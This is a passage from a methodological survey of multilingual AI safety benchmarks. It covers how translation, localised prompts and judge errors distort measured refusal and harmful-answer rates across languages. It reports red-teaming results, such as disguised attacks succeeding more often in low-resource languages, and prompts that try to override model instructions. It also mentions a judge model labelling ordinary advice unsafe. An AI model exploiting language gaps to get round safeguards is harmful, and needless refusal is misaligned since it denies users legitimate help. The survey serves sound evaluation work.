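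Missing prompts are the most serious problem, because translators are most likely to refuse the most harmful ones. Suppose a baking benchmark has 50 blatant prompts, which the tested model always refuses, and 50 subtle ones, of which it refuses 60%. Its refusal rate in English is 80%. If the translator refuses 30 of the blatant prompts, the Somali version has 70 prompts and 50 refusals, a rate of 71%. The benchmark shows a 9-point gap even though the model behaves identically in both languages. Comparing only the 70 prompts available in both languages removes the false gap but leaves out most of the blatant requests. Automatic filters can have the same effect, as when the study of partly translated prompts lost all its copyright requests.

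Designers can track these losses. Ning and colleagues told their translation model to return a fixed sentence if it refused, which makes refusals easy to count. Al Sahili and colleagues kept their four missing translations in the coverage figures. In their Thai trial, GPT-4o failed on five of 70 items under the chosen instructions, and some of those failures looked like refusals. They still used GPT-4o for the repairs, with stricter instructions not to refuse. For M-ALERT, Friedrich and colleagues stopped using general language models to translate after early trials in which the models often replied in English or answered the prompt instead of translating it.

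### Changing the translator

The most direct way to measure the effect of translation is to repeat a test with a different translator and change nothing else. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lost in Translation* with models that act as judges. Each judge saw an image, a question and two answers, and had to pick the better answer. Three Gemini models of decreasing quality translated the questions and answers from English into 24 languages. The table shows the translators' average scores on two quality measures and the accuracy of the largest judge, Qwen3-VL-32B.

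| Translator | LaBSE similarity | CometKiwi score | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.85 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.88 | 0.83 | 64.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.79 | 0.74 | 58.1% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the weakest translator removed more than half of the judge's advantage over chance. Switching from the first translator to the second lowered the CometKiwi score by only 0.02 but lowered the judge's accuracy by 4.4 points.

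The ranking of the judges stayed the same with all three translators, which supports only the claim that translation did not change which judge was best. The differences between languages did depend on the translator, although Laskar and colleagues conclude that they reflect the judges' real behaviour and not the translation. For the smallest judge, the variance in accuracy across languages rose from 1.6 to 13.2 with the weakest translator (from about 1.3 to 3.6 points in standard deviation). A similar effect on refusal rates would create or widen gaps between languages without changing the order of the models. But this experiment measured how accurately judges chose between answers, not how often models refused, and its results cannot be converted into refusal rates.

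Two experiments address the question more directly by giving models human and machine translations of the same safety prompts. In the first, from the MultiJail paper, Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT on human translations and then on machine translations. The average unsafe rate across the nine languages was 10.19% with the human translations and 11.15% with the machine ones. The difference, about 27 answers out of 2,835, is small enough to be due to chance. The English rate was 0.63%, so the average gap from English was 9.6 percentage points with human translations and 10.5 with machine translations.

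*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025) repeated the comparison in four of the languages and found differences of less than five points. In Italian, Arabic and Thai, unsafe answers were usually slightly more common with machine translation. In Bengali, the only low-resource language of the four, they were less common, perhaps because subtleties in the requests were lost in machine translation. A benchmark that relies on machine translation may therefore make a model look safer in a low-resource language than it is.

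Both experiments counted unsafe answers, so they would have missed any refusals that machine translation turned into unusable answers. They would also have missed faults that human and machine translators share, such as a missing equivalent for an English slang word. Within those limits, the choice between human and machine translation explains little of the difference Deng and colleagues found in 2023 between English and the other languages.

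## Translated prompts and locally written prompts

An accurately translated prompt can still be a poor test. "Explain how to bake rye bread at home" translates into Somali without loss of meaning, but few people in Somalia bake rye bread. Someone there trying to get round the baking ban would more likely ask about muufo, a local flatbread. A bilingual checker would rightly pass the rye bread prompt despite this cultural mismatch, because the translation is accurate.

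A prompt that doesn't fit the local context can be odd or meaningless, but it can also ask about something that is legal there. M-ALERT has the same cannabis prompts in five languages, but German law has let adults grow a few plants at home since April 2024, while French law forbids it. Comparing a translation with its original can't reveal such problems. Wang and colleagues inspected a tenth of XSafety's translations and found that more than 99% passed, but still warned that the sentences "may not represent the harm in those cultures".

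Benchmarks use three kinds of prompt in languages other than English:

| Kind | How people make it | Baking example in Somali | Has an English original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Translate the words and keep the setting | How to bake rye bread | Yes |
| Localised | Keep the intent, but change names, places, laws and customs | How to bake muufo | Yes, with a different setting |
| Native | Write the prompt in the language from the start | Whatever a Somali speaker thinks of asking | No |

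### The case for literal translation

Literally translated prompts match one to one across languages, so language is the only planned change. In *Lost in Translation? A Comparative Study on the Cross-Lingual Transfer of Composite Harms*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) defend translation for this reason, calling it a "controlled probe" of where safety training breaks down outside English. Their benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 280 English prompts, half of them adversarial and half about everyday harms. A program translated them into five Indian languages, and bilingual students corrected the results. The table shows averages for three models: GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B.

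| Language | Refusal rate | Neither refused nor harmful | Harmful-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 56.0% | 4.7% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 50.1% | 6.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 48.9% | 10.4% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 59.9% | 10.2% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 56.0% | 22.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 57.5% | 21.1% |

The harmful-answer rate in Gujarati is more than four times the English rate. The requests are the same in both languages, so a different mix of requests cannot explain the gap, but translation faults could. Matching the prompts also doesn't make them good prompts. About 56% of the answers in each language were neither refusals nor harmful, although Shukla and colleagues describe the English share as much smaller.

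The value of matching is clearest in a comparison where the study doesn't use it. Shukla and colleagues compare their Indian languages with European results from another study, in which models refused 83.0% of the French prompts, 39 points above the Hindi rate. But the other study used different models and had an English refusal rate of 82.7%. The French rate is 0.3 points above the English rate in the same study, while the Hindi rate is 4.5 points above the English rate in Shukla and colleagues' study, so these figures are not evidence that models refuse less in Hindi than in French.

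Even so, Shukla and colleagues call translated benchmarks a necessary first step but not a sufficient one.

### The case for local prompts

In *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that translated benchmarks "inherit the harm structure of their English source". Their main example is *jeonse*, a Korean system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit instead of monthly rent. Criminals have built frauds around this system, and translating a general English prompt would not produce a request for help with one.

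XL-SafetyBench covers ten countries, with one language each. For each country, it includes 25 types of harm shared by all ten and 25 specific to that country. Language models proposed the country-specific types and drafted the requests, and two native speakers per country made the final selection. Another program then disguised each request in three ways, which gave 450 prompts per country.

Across ten leading models, attacks succeeded on average 34.5% of the time for the United States, 52.8% for South Korea and 57.0% for the United Arab Emirates, counting answers that gave only partial or indirect guidance as successes. These differences cannot be attributed to language alone because the prompts also differ by country, and Choi and colleagues say that with one country per language they cannot separate the effects of language and country. They also kept only disguises that had worked against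 one of three other models, which may have left harder attacks for some countries than for others.

The models did only slightly worse on the country-specific types of harm (45.3%) than on the shared ones (44.2%). Choi and colleagues think this understates the effect of local content, because prompts for the shared types also mention local banks and apps. They may be right, but the benchmark has no literal versions of those prompts for comparison. Their case is strongest on coverage, because a translated benchmark contains no *jeonse* prompts and its score therefore cannot include failures on them.

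### Translated and localised prompts on the same models

The largest direct comparison is in *How I Aligned Your Model*, from October 2026. A program removes the harmful words from an English prompt, leaving a template with labelled gaps, and translates the template. It fills the gaps with generic harmful terms to make a translated prompt. It uses real groups, places or events from the relevant culture to make a localised one, and may reword the text around them. The study used 200 source prompts from the HarmBench collection, in 60 languages, and 500 from WildGuard, in 44. The table shows harmful-answer rates.

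| Model | HarmBench, original English | HarmBench, translated | HarmBench, localised | WildGuard, translated | WildGuard, localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 1.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 10.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 5.6% | 4.5% |
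| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.5% | 8.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 14.2% | 9.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

Localised prompts usually drew fewer harmful answers than translated ones. For Apertus-8B, which type drew fewer depends on the prompt collection. But the averages cover different sets of prompts, because local names fit only some templates. On HarmBench, each model received about 174,000 translated prompts and 10,000 localised ones. When the researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only the terms inserted into it, local and generic terms drew harmful answers about equally often. The lower averages for localised prompts therefore probably come from the rewording, or from which prompts had a localised version.

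The study also argues that localised prompts expose failures that translation misses. Fewer than half of the harmful requests that succeeded with a local or generic term succeeded with both. Of those that succeeded with only one, about 45% needed the local term. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because changing one generic term for another also makes a large difference. On HarmBench, at least 83% of each model's harmful answers came from templates that worked with some terms and failed with others. A second batch of generic terms might have exposed just as many new failures.

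Individual languages can differ from the average. In Hausa, seven of the eight models gave harmful answers more often to the localised prompts. The rate rose from 11.0% to 19.9% for Llama and from 11.1% to 38.6% for Apertus-v1.5-8B. The published percentages imply that there were 176 localised Hausa prompts, enough to make chance a poor explanation for the Apertus increase, even allowing for the fact that Hausa was picked out from 59 languages. But all the models received the same prompts, so an unusual batch could have raised most of the rates together. The prompts also kept the harm labels of their English originals, although according to the study, changes such as naming a real extremist group can make a request more severe than its label suggests.

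Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared literal and localised prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For their dataset, LoDNA, native speakers corrected machine translations of an English collection and then rewrote them to suit local usage. The researchers considered automatic judges unreliable in these languages, so they instead calculated how likely a model was to produce one of a set of standard refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average probability was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. The probability rose with localisation for Llama and fell for Mistral.

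A difference of 0.1 points is not evidence of an effect in either direction when it is published without a prompt count or an interval. These refusal rates are not evidence of one either, although Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models fail to start a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. A model that refuses in different wording also scores close to zero, and without a figure for English prompts, we can't tell what a model that refuses reliably would score.

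They also compared the models' internal activity. In each language, they subtracted the average activity on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones. The results for literal and localised prompts pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, where 1 is identical), while most had little in common with the English result. But the literal and localised calculations subtract the same harmless average, which raises their similarity. The prompts can also be nearly identical. One Swahili pair differs only in the word used for "fake". In one Hausa pair, the change is too large, because the literal version asks about American Indians and the localised one asks about people of India born in America.

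Ning and colleagues tested nine models on LinguaSafe, which contains all three kinds of prompt, but they report scores only by language and type of harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's vulnerability score (lower is better) was 28.3 in Hungarian, 14.0 in English and 5.9 in Thai. Because the team collected native material from forums and social media separately for each language, some of that spread may come from differences in what people posted. Separate scores for the translated prompts would help show how much.

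### Designs that separate language from content

Suppose a model gives harmful answers more often to localised Somali prompts than to literal translations. Its safety training may be weaker on Somali topics, the localised prompts may be harder to refuse in any language, or they may contain a different mix of harms.

If the literal and localised prompt sets contain different mixes of harm types, their overall refusal rates can differ even if the model refuses each type at the same rate in both sets. Pairing every localised prompt with the literal prompt it came from removes this problem.

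To find out whether the localised prompts are simply harder, a designer can also write them in English. Each request then exists in four versions, as in this invented example:

| Refusal rate | European setting | Somali setting |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 84% |
| Somali | 80% | 66% |

The refusal rate is 24 points lower for the fully localised Somali prompts than for the original English ones. Comparing all four versions splits this gap into three parts. Changing only the language lowers the rate by 10 points, and changing only the setting, with the prompts still in English, lowers it by 6. The remaining 8 points appear only when both are changed. This interaction is the best evidence of weaker safety on local matters in the local language, provided that neither a bad translation nor the judge has caused it. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, describes such a pattern,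 in which harmful prompts with a cultural framing are still refused at high rates in English but not in the West African languages.

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) used the four-version design for English and Korean. Native speakers adapted 670 security-related prompts by replacing American institutions, people and places with Korean ones, and translated another 565 prompts that had no local content. The score is a weighted share of the harmful details in each answer, not a refusal rate. The Korean versions generally scored as less harmful, although Lee and colleagues had expected the Korean setting to weaken the models' safeguards. The effect of the setting varied between models, and in some it cancelled part of the reduction in harm scores that came from using Korean.

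The language effect also depended on how the prompts were phrased. When the researchers asked directly, without the disguises, the reduction in Korean became small for closed models and reversed for open ones. In an earlier benchmark, CAGE, Korean-adapted prompts had drawn more harmful answers than translated ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that the results differ because CAGE covers broader harms, uses prompts written by a language model and scores answers only as successes or failures.

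Replacing a name can also change a prompt's difficulty. One substitution replaces Groom Lake, the site of the American base known as Area 51, with South Korea's Anheung Test Site. If a model has less information about Anheung, its answer will contain fewer harmful details, even if it is no more likely to refuse.

Native prompts have no English original, but the designer can translate them into English. Choi and colleagues did this for seven countries with a separate set of prompts, which test whether a model notices a local taboo inside an ordinary request. The average detection rate was 47.5% in both the local languages and English. But the models did better in the local language for all three European countries, by 0.9 to 6.3 points, and better in English for the other four, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. These differences are small and Choi and colleagues treat them as suggestive, but the design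 compares languages on content that local people selected.

### Claims about language and claims about speakers

To show that a model behaves differently because a request is in Somali, researchers need matched prompts. Locally written prompts alone are not enough, however natural they are, because they are not matched. Literal translations can show the effect for the requests they contain, if the translations are sound. The four-version design can also show whether the effect holds in a Somali setting.

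A claim about the risk to Somali speakers needs prompts that resemble what people in their communities ask:

overall harmful-answer rate = sum over types of request of (share of real harmful requests × harmful-answer rate for that type)

Literal translations can leave out local types of request and phrase the others in ways no local person would. Locally written prompts can represent local requests better, but only if the designer samples them for that purpose. XL-SafetyBench favours country-specific requests and keeps disguises that have already worked, so its 52.8% for South Korea measures how well models withstand prepared attacks, not how often harmful requests from ordinary Korean users succeed.

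Speakers of one language also live under different laws and customs. Prompts about *jeonse* fraud are much more relevant to tenants in Seoul than to Korean speakers in Los Angeles. Choi and colleagues plan to compare countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina, which would show how much the results vary by country when the language stays the same.

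## Judge errors that differ between languages

The fourth premise is that the judge labels answers equally accurately in both languages. To test it, we need to know the judge's error rates in each.

### How labelling errors become a gap

A judge's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals. Its specificity is the share of true non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals. The refusals that a judge reports are the true ones it recognizes plus the other answers it mistakes for refusals:

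observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a model refuses 90% of baking prompts in both English and Somali, but the judge is better at English:

| | English | Somali |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Refusals correctly labelled, share of all answers | 88.2% | 81.0% |
| Other answers labelled as refusals, share of all answers | 0.2% | 0.5% |
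| Observed refusal rate | 88.4% | 81.5% |

The judge reports a language gap of 6.9 points where there is none.

Errors that are the same in both languages have a different effect. Subtracting one observed rate from the other then gives

observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The factor in brackets, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If the judge had the Somali error rates in both languages, J would be 0.85, so a true gap of 20 points would be measured as 17 and a true gap of zero would still be measured as zero. Equal error rates therefore shrink the measured gap between languages but cannot create one.

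When the true rates are equal and the errors are not, the false gap is

(English sensitivity − Somali sensitivity) × true rate − (English specificity − Somali specificity) × (1 − true rate)

In the example, the first term is 7.2 points and the second is 0.3. Sensitivity matters far more here because 90% of the answers are refusals. If the model refused 20% of the prompts, the same judge would produce a gap of −0.8 points, and Somali would look slightly safer.

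Unequal errors can also hide a real gap. Suppose the true Somali rate is 80%, and the judge recognizes 98% of Somali refusals but mistakes 40% of the other answers for refusals, perhaps because many are gibberish. The observed Somali rate is then 86.4%, and a true gap of 10 points appears to be 2 points.

A judge can be accurate overall and still make more errors in some languages than in others. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) illustrates this problem by comparing types of follow-up prompt instead of languages. The prompts put varying pressure on a model to make claims about films, cities and scientists that do not exist. In a balanced sample of 288 answers, the automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916. (F1 combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives found, and 1 is perfect.) But its false-positive rate, the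 share of actual negatives it labelled positive, ranged from 2.6% for one type of prompt to 33.3% for another. These two rates come from only 38 and 21 answers, and a statistical test did not rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

A second sample of 300 matched cases gave firmer evidence. The difference between two kinds of prompt was 9.3 points under the scorer's labels and 2.3 points under the reference labels, a distortion of 7.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 12.8). The reference labels came from another language model, so the true distortion could be larger or smaller.

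### The joint testing exercise

Evidence on how judge errors differ between languages comes from the international exercise in which annotators noticed indirect refusals. Government AI safety institutes and similar bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part, and Vij and colleagues published the results in January 2026. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages and reported the results without saying which model was which. A third, unnamed model judged the answers, and people then labelled the same answers.

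The full set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to override a model's instructions, 148 prompts about privacy, and 100 each about intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The Farsi set had only 248 prompts and the Cantonese set 148, and neither included the override attempts. In every other language except English, the judge and annotators disagreed most on those attempts.

The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages. Disagreements were rarer in Kiswahili but tended to be in the opposite direction.

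| Language | Judge–human disagreement | What the annotators reported |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | The judge missed many refusals and many harmful answers |
| Telugu | 15.0% | It accepted step-by-step harmful help that ended with a section on ethics |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% | It accepted answers that leaked part of a protected name |
| Farsi | 8.9% | It missed refusals unless they opened the answer |
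| French | 8.3% | It disagreed mostly about refusals, and rarely about whether an answer was acceptable |
| Korean | 6.7% | The reviewers also disagreed among themselves |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | It labelled more answers as refusals than people did |

The disagreement rate counts both missed refusals and extra ones, but these errors offset each other in the refusal rate. With a disagreement rate of 18.9%, the refusal rate could therefore be off by anything from zero to 18.9 points. If a model refused equally often in Farsi and Kiswahili, but the judge missed refusals in Farsi and counted extra ones in Kiswahili, the model would look safer in Kiswahili than in Farsi.

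For Japanese, the Japanese team published the counts needed to calculate sensitivity. They cover 400 answers per model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to the annotators | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals that the judge also found | 67 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 44% | 67% |
| Other answers that the judge labelled as refusals | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal rate according to the annotators | 38.0% | 56.0% |
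| Refusal rate according to the judge | 16.8% | 37.5% |

All of the judge's errors were refusals that it counted as non-refusals, which lowered the two refusal rates by 21 and 18.5 points. If the judge had made no errors in English and the models had refused equally often in both languages, the measured rates would still have differed between languages by those amounts.

Poor comprehension of Japanese is only one possible cause of the judge's errors. The Japanese team noted that 62% of the outputs in this test were in English, so many of the errors may concern English text. The annotators may also have counted polite deflections as refusals, while the judge counted only explicit ones. They could see the judge's labels and the name of the model, which probably made them agree with the judge more often.

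Disagreements in the exercise most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning. They appeared in English, especially on privacy, and in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. If models gave such answers more often in some languages than in others, this judge's error rates would differ between languages even if it understood every language perfectly.

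### What the human labels leave open

The exercise also compared safety between languages and found that, for both models, the share of acceptable answers in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English figure. An answer counted as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm, whether or not it was a refusal. These comparisons use the annotators' labels, so the judge's errors do not affect them. If they had used the judge's labels, a disagreement rate of 15% or more in Japanese and Telugu could have created or hidden a gap as large as any the exercise found.

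Human labels have errors too, and the exercise had few people to catch them. The Telugu and Farsi answers each had only one annotator. Korean had four reviewers, who often disagreed, and sometimes one reversed an earlier decision on seeing the same answer again. The institutes attribute over 80% of the differences between English and non-English labels to real differences in the answers. Most of the rest arose because annotators judged similar answers differently. In one case, a French annotator found an answer detailed enough to act on, but an English annotator found a very similar one not detailed enough.

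The annotators also differed on what counted as a refusal. When a model called an activity illegal and suggested lawful alternatives without declining outright, the Mandarin annotators recorded no refusal. The Cantonese annotator called this an implicit refusal, and the French team counted some answers as refusals even though they gave a warning and harmless general information. The refusal rates from human annotators therefore measure slightly different things in these languages.

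The correct label can also depend on the law. One Cantonese prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team was assessing answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where the copyright expired on 1 January 2016, fifty years after the end of the year Eliot died. A request for the text is lawful there, so a judge that labels a refusal as the correct response is wrong, even if it understands Cantonese perfectly.

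The results also come from a single run per language. The institutes had compared three runs in English and two in Japanese beforehand and considered them consistent enough, but they did not check this in most of the other languages. At least part of the testing took place before February 2025, so the error rates are for a judge from that period. Error rates have to be measured separately in each language whichever judge is used.

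### Six judges on the same answers

Without human labels, researchers can still test whether judges agree with one another and whether a judge gives the same label when an answer is translated. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues did both in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (May 2026). They had GPT-4o-mini answer 56 prompts about violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics, and 300 that asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance or for automated decisions about people. They used Google Translate to translate the prompts and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, judged every version.

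The table shows how well the six judges agreed on whether an answer was a refusal. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects agreement for chance, but it works with more than two labellers.

| Language | Violence: raw agreement | Violence: alpha | Advice: raw agreement | Advice: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.5% | 0.90 | 99.8% | 0.40 |
| French | 95.2% | 0.90 | 99.6% | 0.30 |
| Arabic | 94.7% | 0.89 | 99.8% | 0.60 |
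| Farsi | 95.1% | 0.89 | 99.6% | 0.30 |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 0.93 | 99.7% | 0.60 |
| Telugu | 96.2% | 0.92 | 99.2% | 0.05 |

(The published French and Farsi figures for advice are identical on all six criteria in the study, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

On violent content, the judges agreed well in every language. Each judge was also fairly consistent with itself across translations, with alphas from 0.86 to 0.99. On advice, alpha was much lower even though raw agreement was higher, because refusals were so rare.

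### Why kappa can be low when agreement is high

The formula for kappa is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two labellers would agree if each assigned labels at random but in the same proportions as before. Suppose two judges label 300 answers, and each finds three refusals. By chance alone, they would agree on 98.02% of the answers (0.01² + 0.99²), because nearly everything is a non-refusal. The result then depends entirely on a few answers:

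| Refusals that both judges found | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 98.0% | −0.01 |
| 1 of 3 | 98.7% | 0.33 |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 0.66 |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 1.00 |

If half of the 300 answers were refusals, a raw agreement of 98.7% would give a kappa of 0.97. GPT-4o-mini hardly ever refused in the advice test, so the low alphas mostly reflect how few refusals there were to agree on. They are not good evidence that judges recognize refusals poorly in Telugu.

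The judges disagreed more about whether advice was safe. Raw agreement was only 74% to 79%, and alpha was slightly below zero in every language. Claude Haiku 4.5 probably caused much of this disagreement by calling most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, called one Hindi answer unsafe because it lacked a warning, but accepted the English original, which also lacked one.

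Skewed labels also make kappa a poor test of the fourth premise. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 in both languages. If a model refuses 50% of the prompts in one language and 98% in the other, the judge agrees with human labels 95% of the time in both, but its kappa is 0.90 in the first and 0.41 in the second. Kappas can also be similar when error rates differ. Comparing judge quality between languages therefore requires sensitivity and specificity, along with the counts used to calculate them.

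Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels to compare with, so high consistency doesn't show that the judges were accurate either. All six could have missed the same indirect refusal. Their design also made such misses less likely, because a machine translation of an English answer keeps its structure. A refusal that begins "I'm sorry, I can't" still begins that way in Farsi. In the joint testing exercise, models wrote their own Farsi answers and often explained themselves before declining, and the judge missed the refusal. Judges seem to recognize a standard refusal in any of these languages, but a model may not phrase its refusals that way, so the two results are compatible.

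### Higher scores in lower-resource languages

Some judges give a score instead of a label, and the evaluator counts an answer as acceptable if the score is above a threshold. Zhou, Resck and colleagues reported in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (July 2026) that such scores depend on the language. They used prompts and answers professionally translated into 22 languages besides English, so the content was the same in every language. Four general models rated the answers from 1 to 5, and four reward models, which are trained to score answers, gave numerical scores.

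Languages with less text on the web got higher scores. The difference between the most and least generously scored languages was 0.4 to 0.5 points on the five-point scale. Almost every evaluator gave some of its highest scores to Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and some of its lowest to English, French and Italian. For the reward models, the rank correlation between a language's score and its share of Common Crawl was −0.81, where −1 would mean an exactly reversed order.

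The usual check on such evaluators, pairwise accuracy, does not detect this bias. It measures how often the evaluator scores the better of two answers higher. If every Hindi score rises by half a point, the ranking of the Hindi answers stays the same, but more of them pass a fixed threshold. With the threshold at the median score, the share of answers the reward models accepted differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points, even though pairwise accuracy was mostly above 90%. On safety prompts, one reward model accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

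Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in two further judges. On safety prompts, the gap in acceptance between languages was 19.6 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 32.7 points for Qwen3-32B. They suggest that judges give higher scores when their uncertainty about a text is higher. Scores did rise with uncertainty, but they still differed between languages after the researchers controlled for uncertainty.

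A generous judge would pass more harmful answers as safe in lower-resource languages, making those languages look safer than they are. Missed refusals have the opposite effect, and a benchmark that reports both a refusal rate and a safety score may suffer from both errors. It is uncertain how far the result applies to refusal labels, because the evaluators rated overall quality, not whether an answer was a refusal. The bias could also be larger or take another form in Somali or Twi, which have far less text available than Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic.

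A separate threshold for each language would remove the bias if the evaluator knew which language each text was in. Zhou and colleagues object that deployed filters have to detect the language automatically and can get it wrong when a text mixes languages. A benchmark designer knows the language of every prompt, but not always the language of the answer. In the joint testing exercise, for example, one model answered more than 75% of the Telugu prompts in English.

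### Correcting the rates with human labels

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, its errors can be removed from the observed rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models as judges. It solves the first equation in this section for the true rate:

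corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Somali, this gives (0.815 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ 0.85, or 90%. An evaluator estimates the two error rates from a calibration sample, a set of answers that people have labelled as well as the judge. Human labellers for English are easier to find, so it is tempting to calibrate the judge in English and use the result everywhere:

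| | English | Somali | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 88.4% | 81.5% | 6.9 points |
| Both corrected with the English error rates | 90.0% | 82.8% | 7.2 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 points |

English calibration slightly widens the false gap, because the formula divides the observed gap by the English J of 0.96. A weaker judge would have a lower J, which would widen the gap more. A J of 0.3 would more than triple it.

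In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied the same mistake with two models instead of two languages. The models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, so their true scores were known. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it was 12.7 points behind according to the raw labels of one judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that deficit to 33.0 points, with an interval of 19 to 49 points that excluded the true difference. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so no single calibration could fit both.

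Fiedler recommends reporting J for each group and the difference between the two values, with intervals. But shared calibration can mislead even when the difference in J is small. In mathematics, the intervals for that difference included zero, and shared calibration still turned a true difference of 0.3 points into one of 8.9 points in the wrong direction.

The Japanese counts from the joint testing exercise show that a judge's calibration on one model may not carry over to another, even in the same language. The judge's sensitivity was 44% for Model 1 (Wilson interval 36% to 52%) and 67% for Model 2 (61% to 73%). Correcting Model 2's observed rate of 37.5% with Model 1's sensitivity gives 85%, but the annotators found 56%. This correction would widen the difference between the models from 18 points to 47.

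### How precise a correction can be

Calibrating in the right language removes the bias but adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ m₀ + t² × Se(1 − Se) ÷ m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of answers that only the judge has labelled, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. People have labelled m₁ answers as refusals and m₀ as non-refusals.

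Suppose Somali speakers have labelled 50 refusals and the judge recognized 45 of them. The 95% margin on the sensitivity is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 50), or 8.3 points. The correction multiplies this by the true rate of 0.9 and divides it by J, 0.85, which leaves a margin of 8.8 points on the refusal rate from sensitivity alone. That is larger than the 6.9-point false gap that the correction is meant to remove. Reducing this margin to 3 points would take about 430 labelled refusals. Using 50 labelled non-refusals adds a margin of only 0.7 points, since the model rarely fails to refuse, and using 200 benchmark prompts adds 6.3. Together, the three sources give a margin of about 11 points.

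With so few labels, an evaluator might do better to use only the human labels and ignore the judge. If the true refusal rate is 90%, the evaluator needs to label about 56 randomly chosen answers to find 50 refusals, and the refusal rate among those 56 has a margin of error of 7.9 points with no correction for judge error. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the corrected rate to be more precise than the human labels alone, given unlimited judge labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% when the true rate is 50%, and by the same formula at least 93% when it is 90%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for that task.

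### Prediction-powered estimators

Prediction-powered inference uses the same human labels differently. Instead of estimating sensitivity and specificity, it measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate in the labelled sample, and shifts the judge's overall rate by that amount:

corrected rate = judge's rate on the other answers + (human rate − judge's rate) in the labelled sample

A tuned version relies on the judge only as far as its labels are informative:

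corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain version, and setting it to 0 gives the human rate alone. The best value lies in between and depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For the Somali judge, it is about 0.51 when there are many more judged answers than human-labelled ones.

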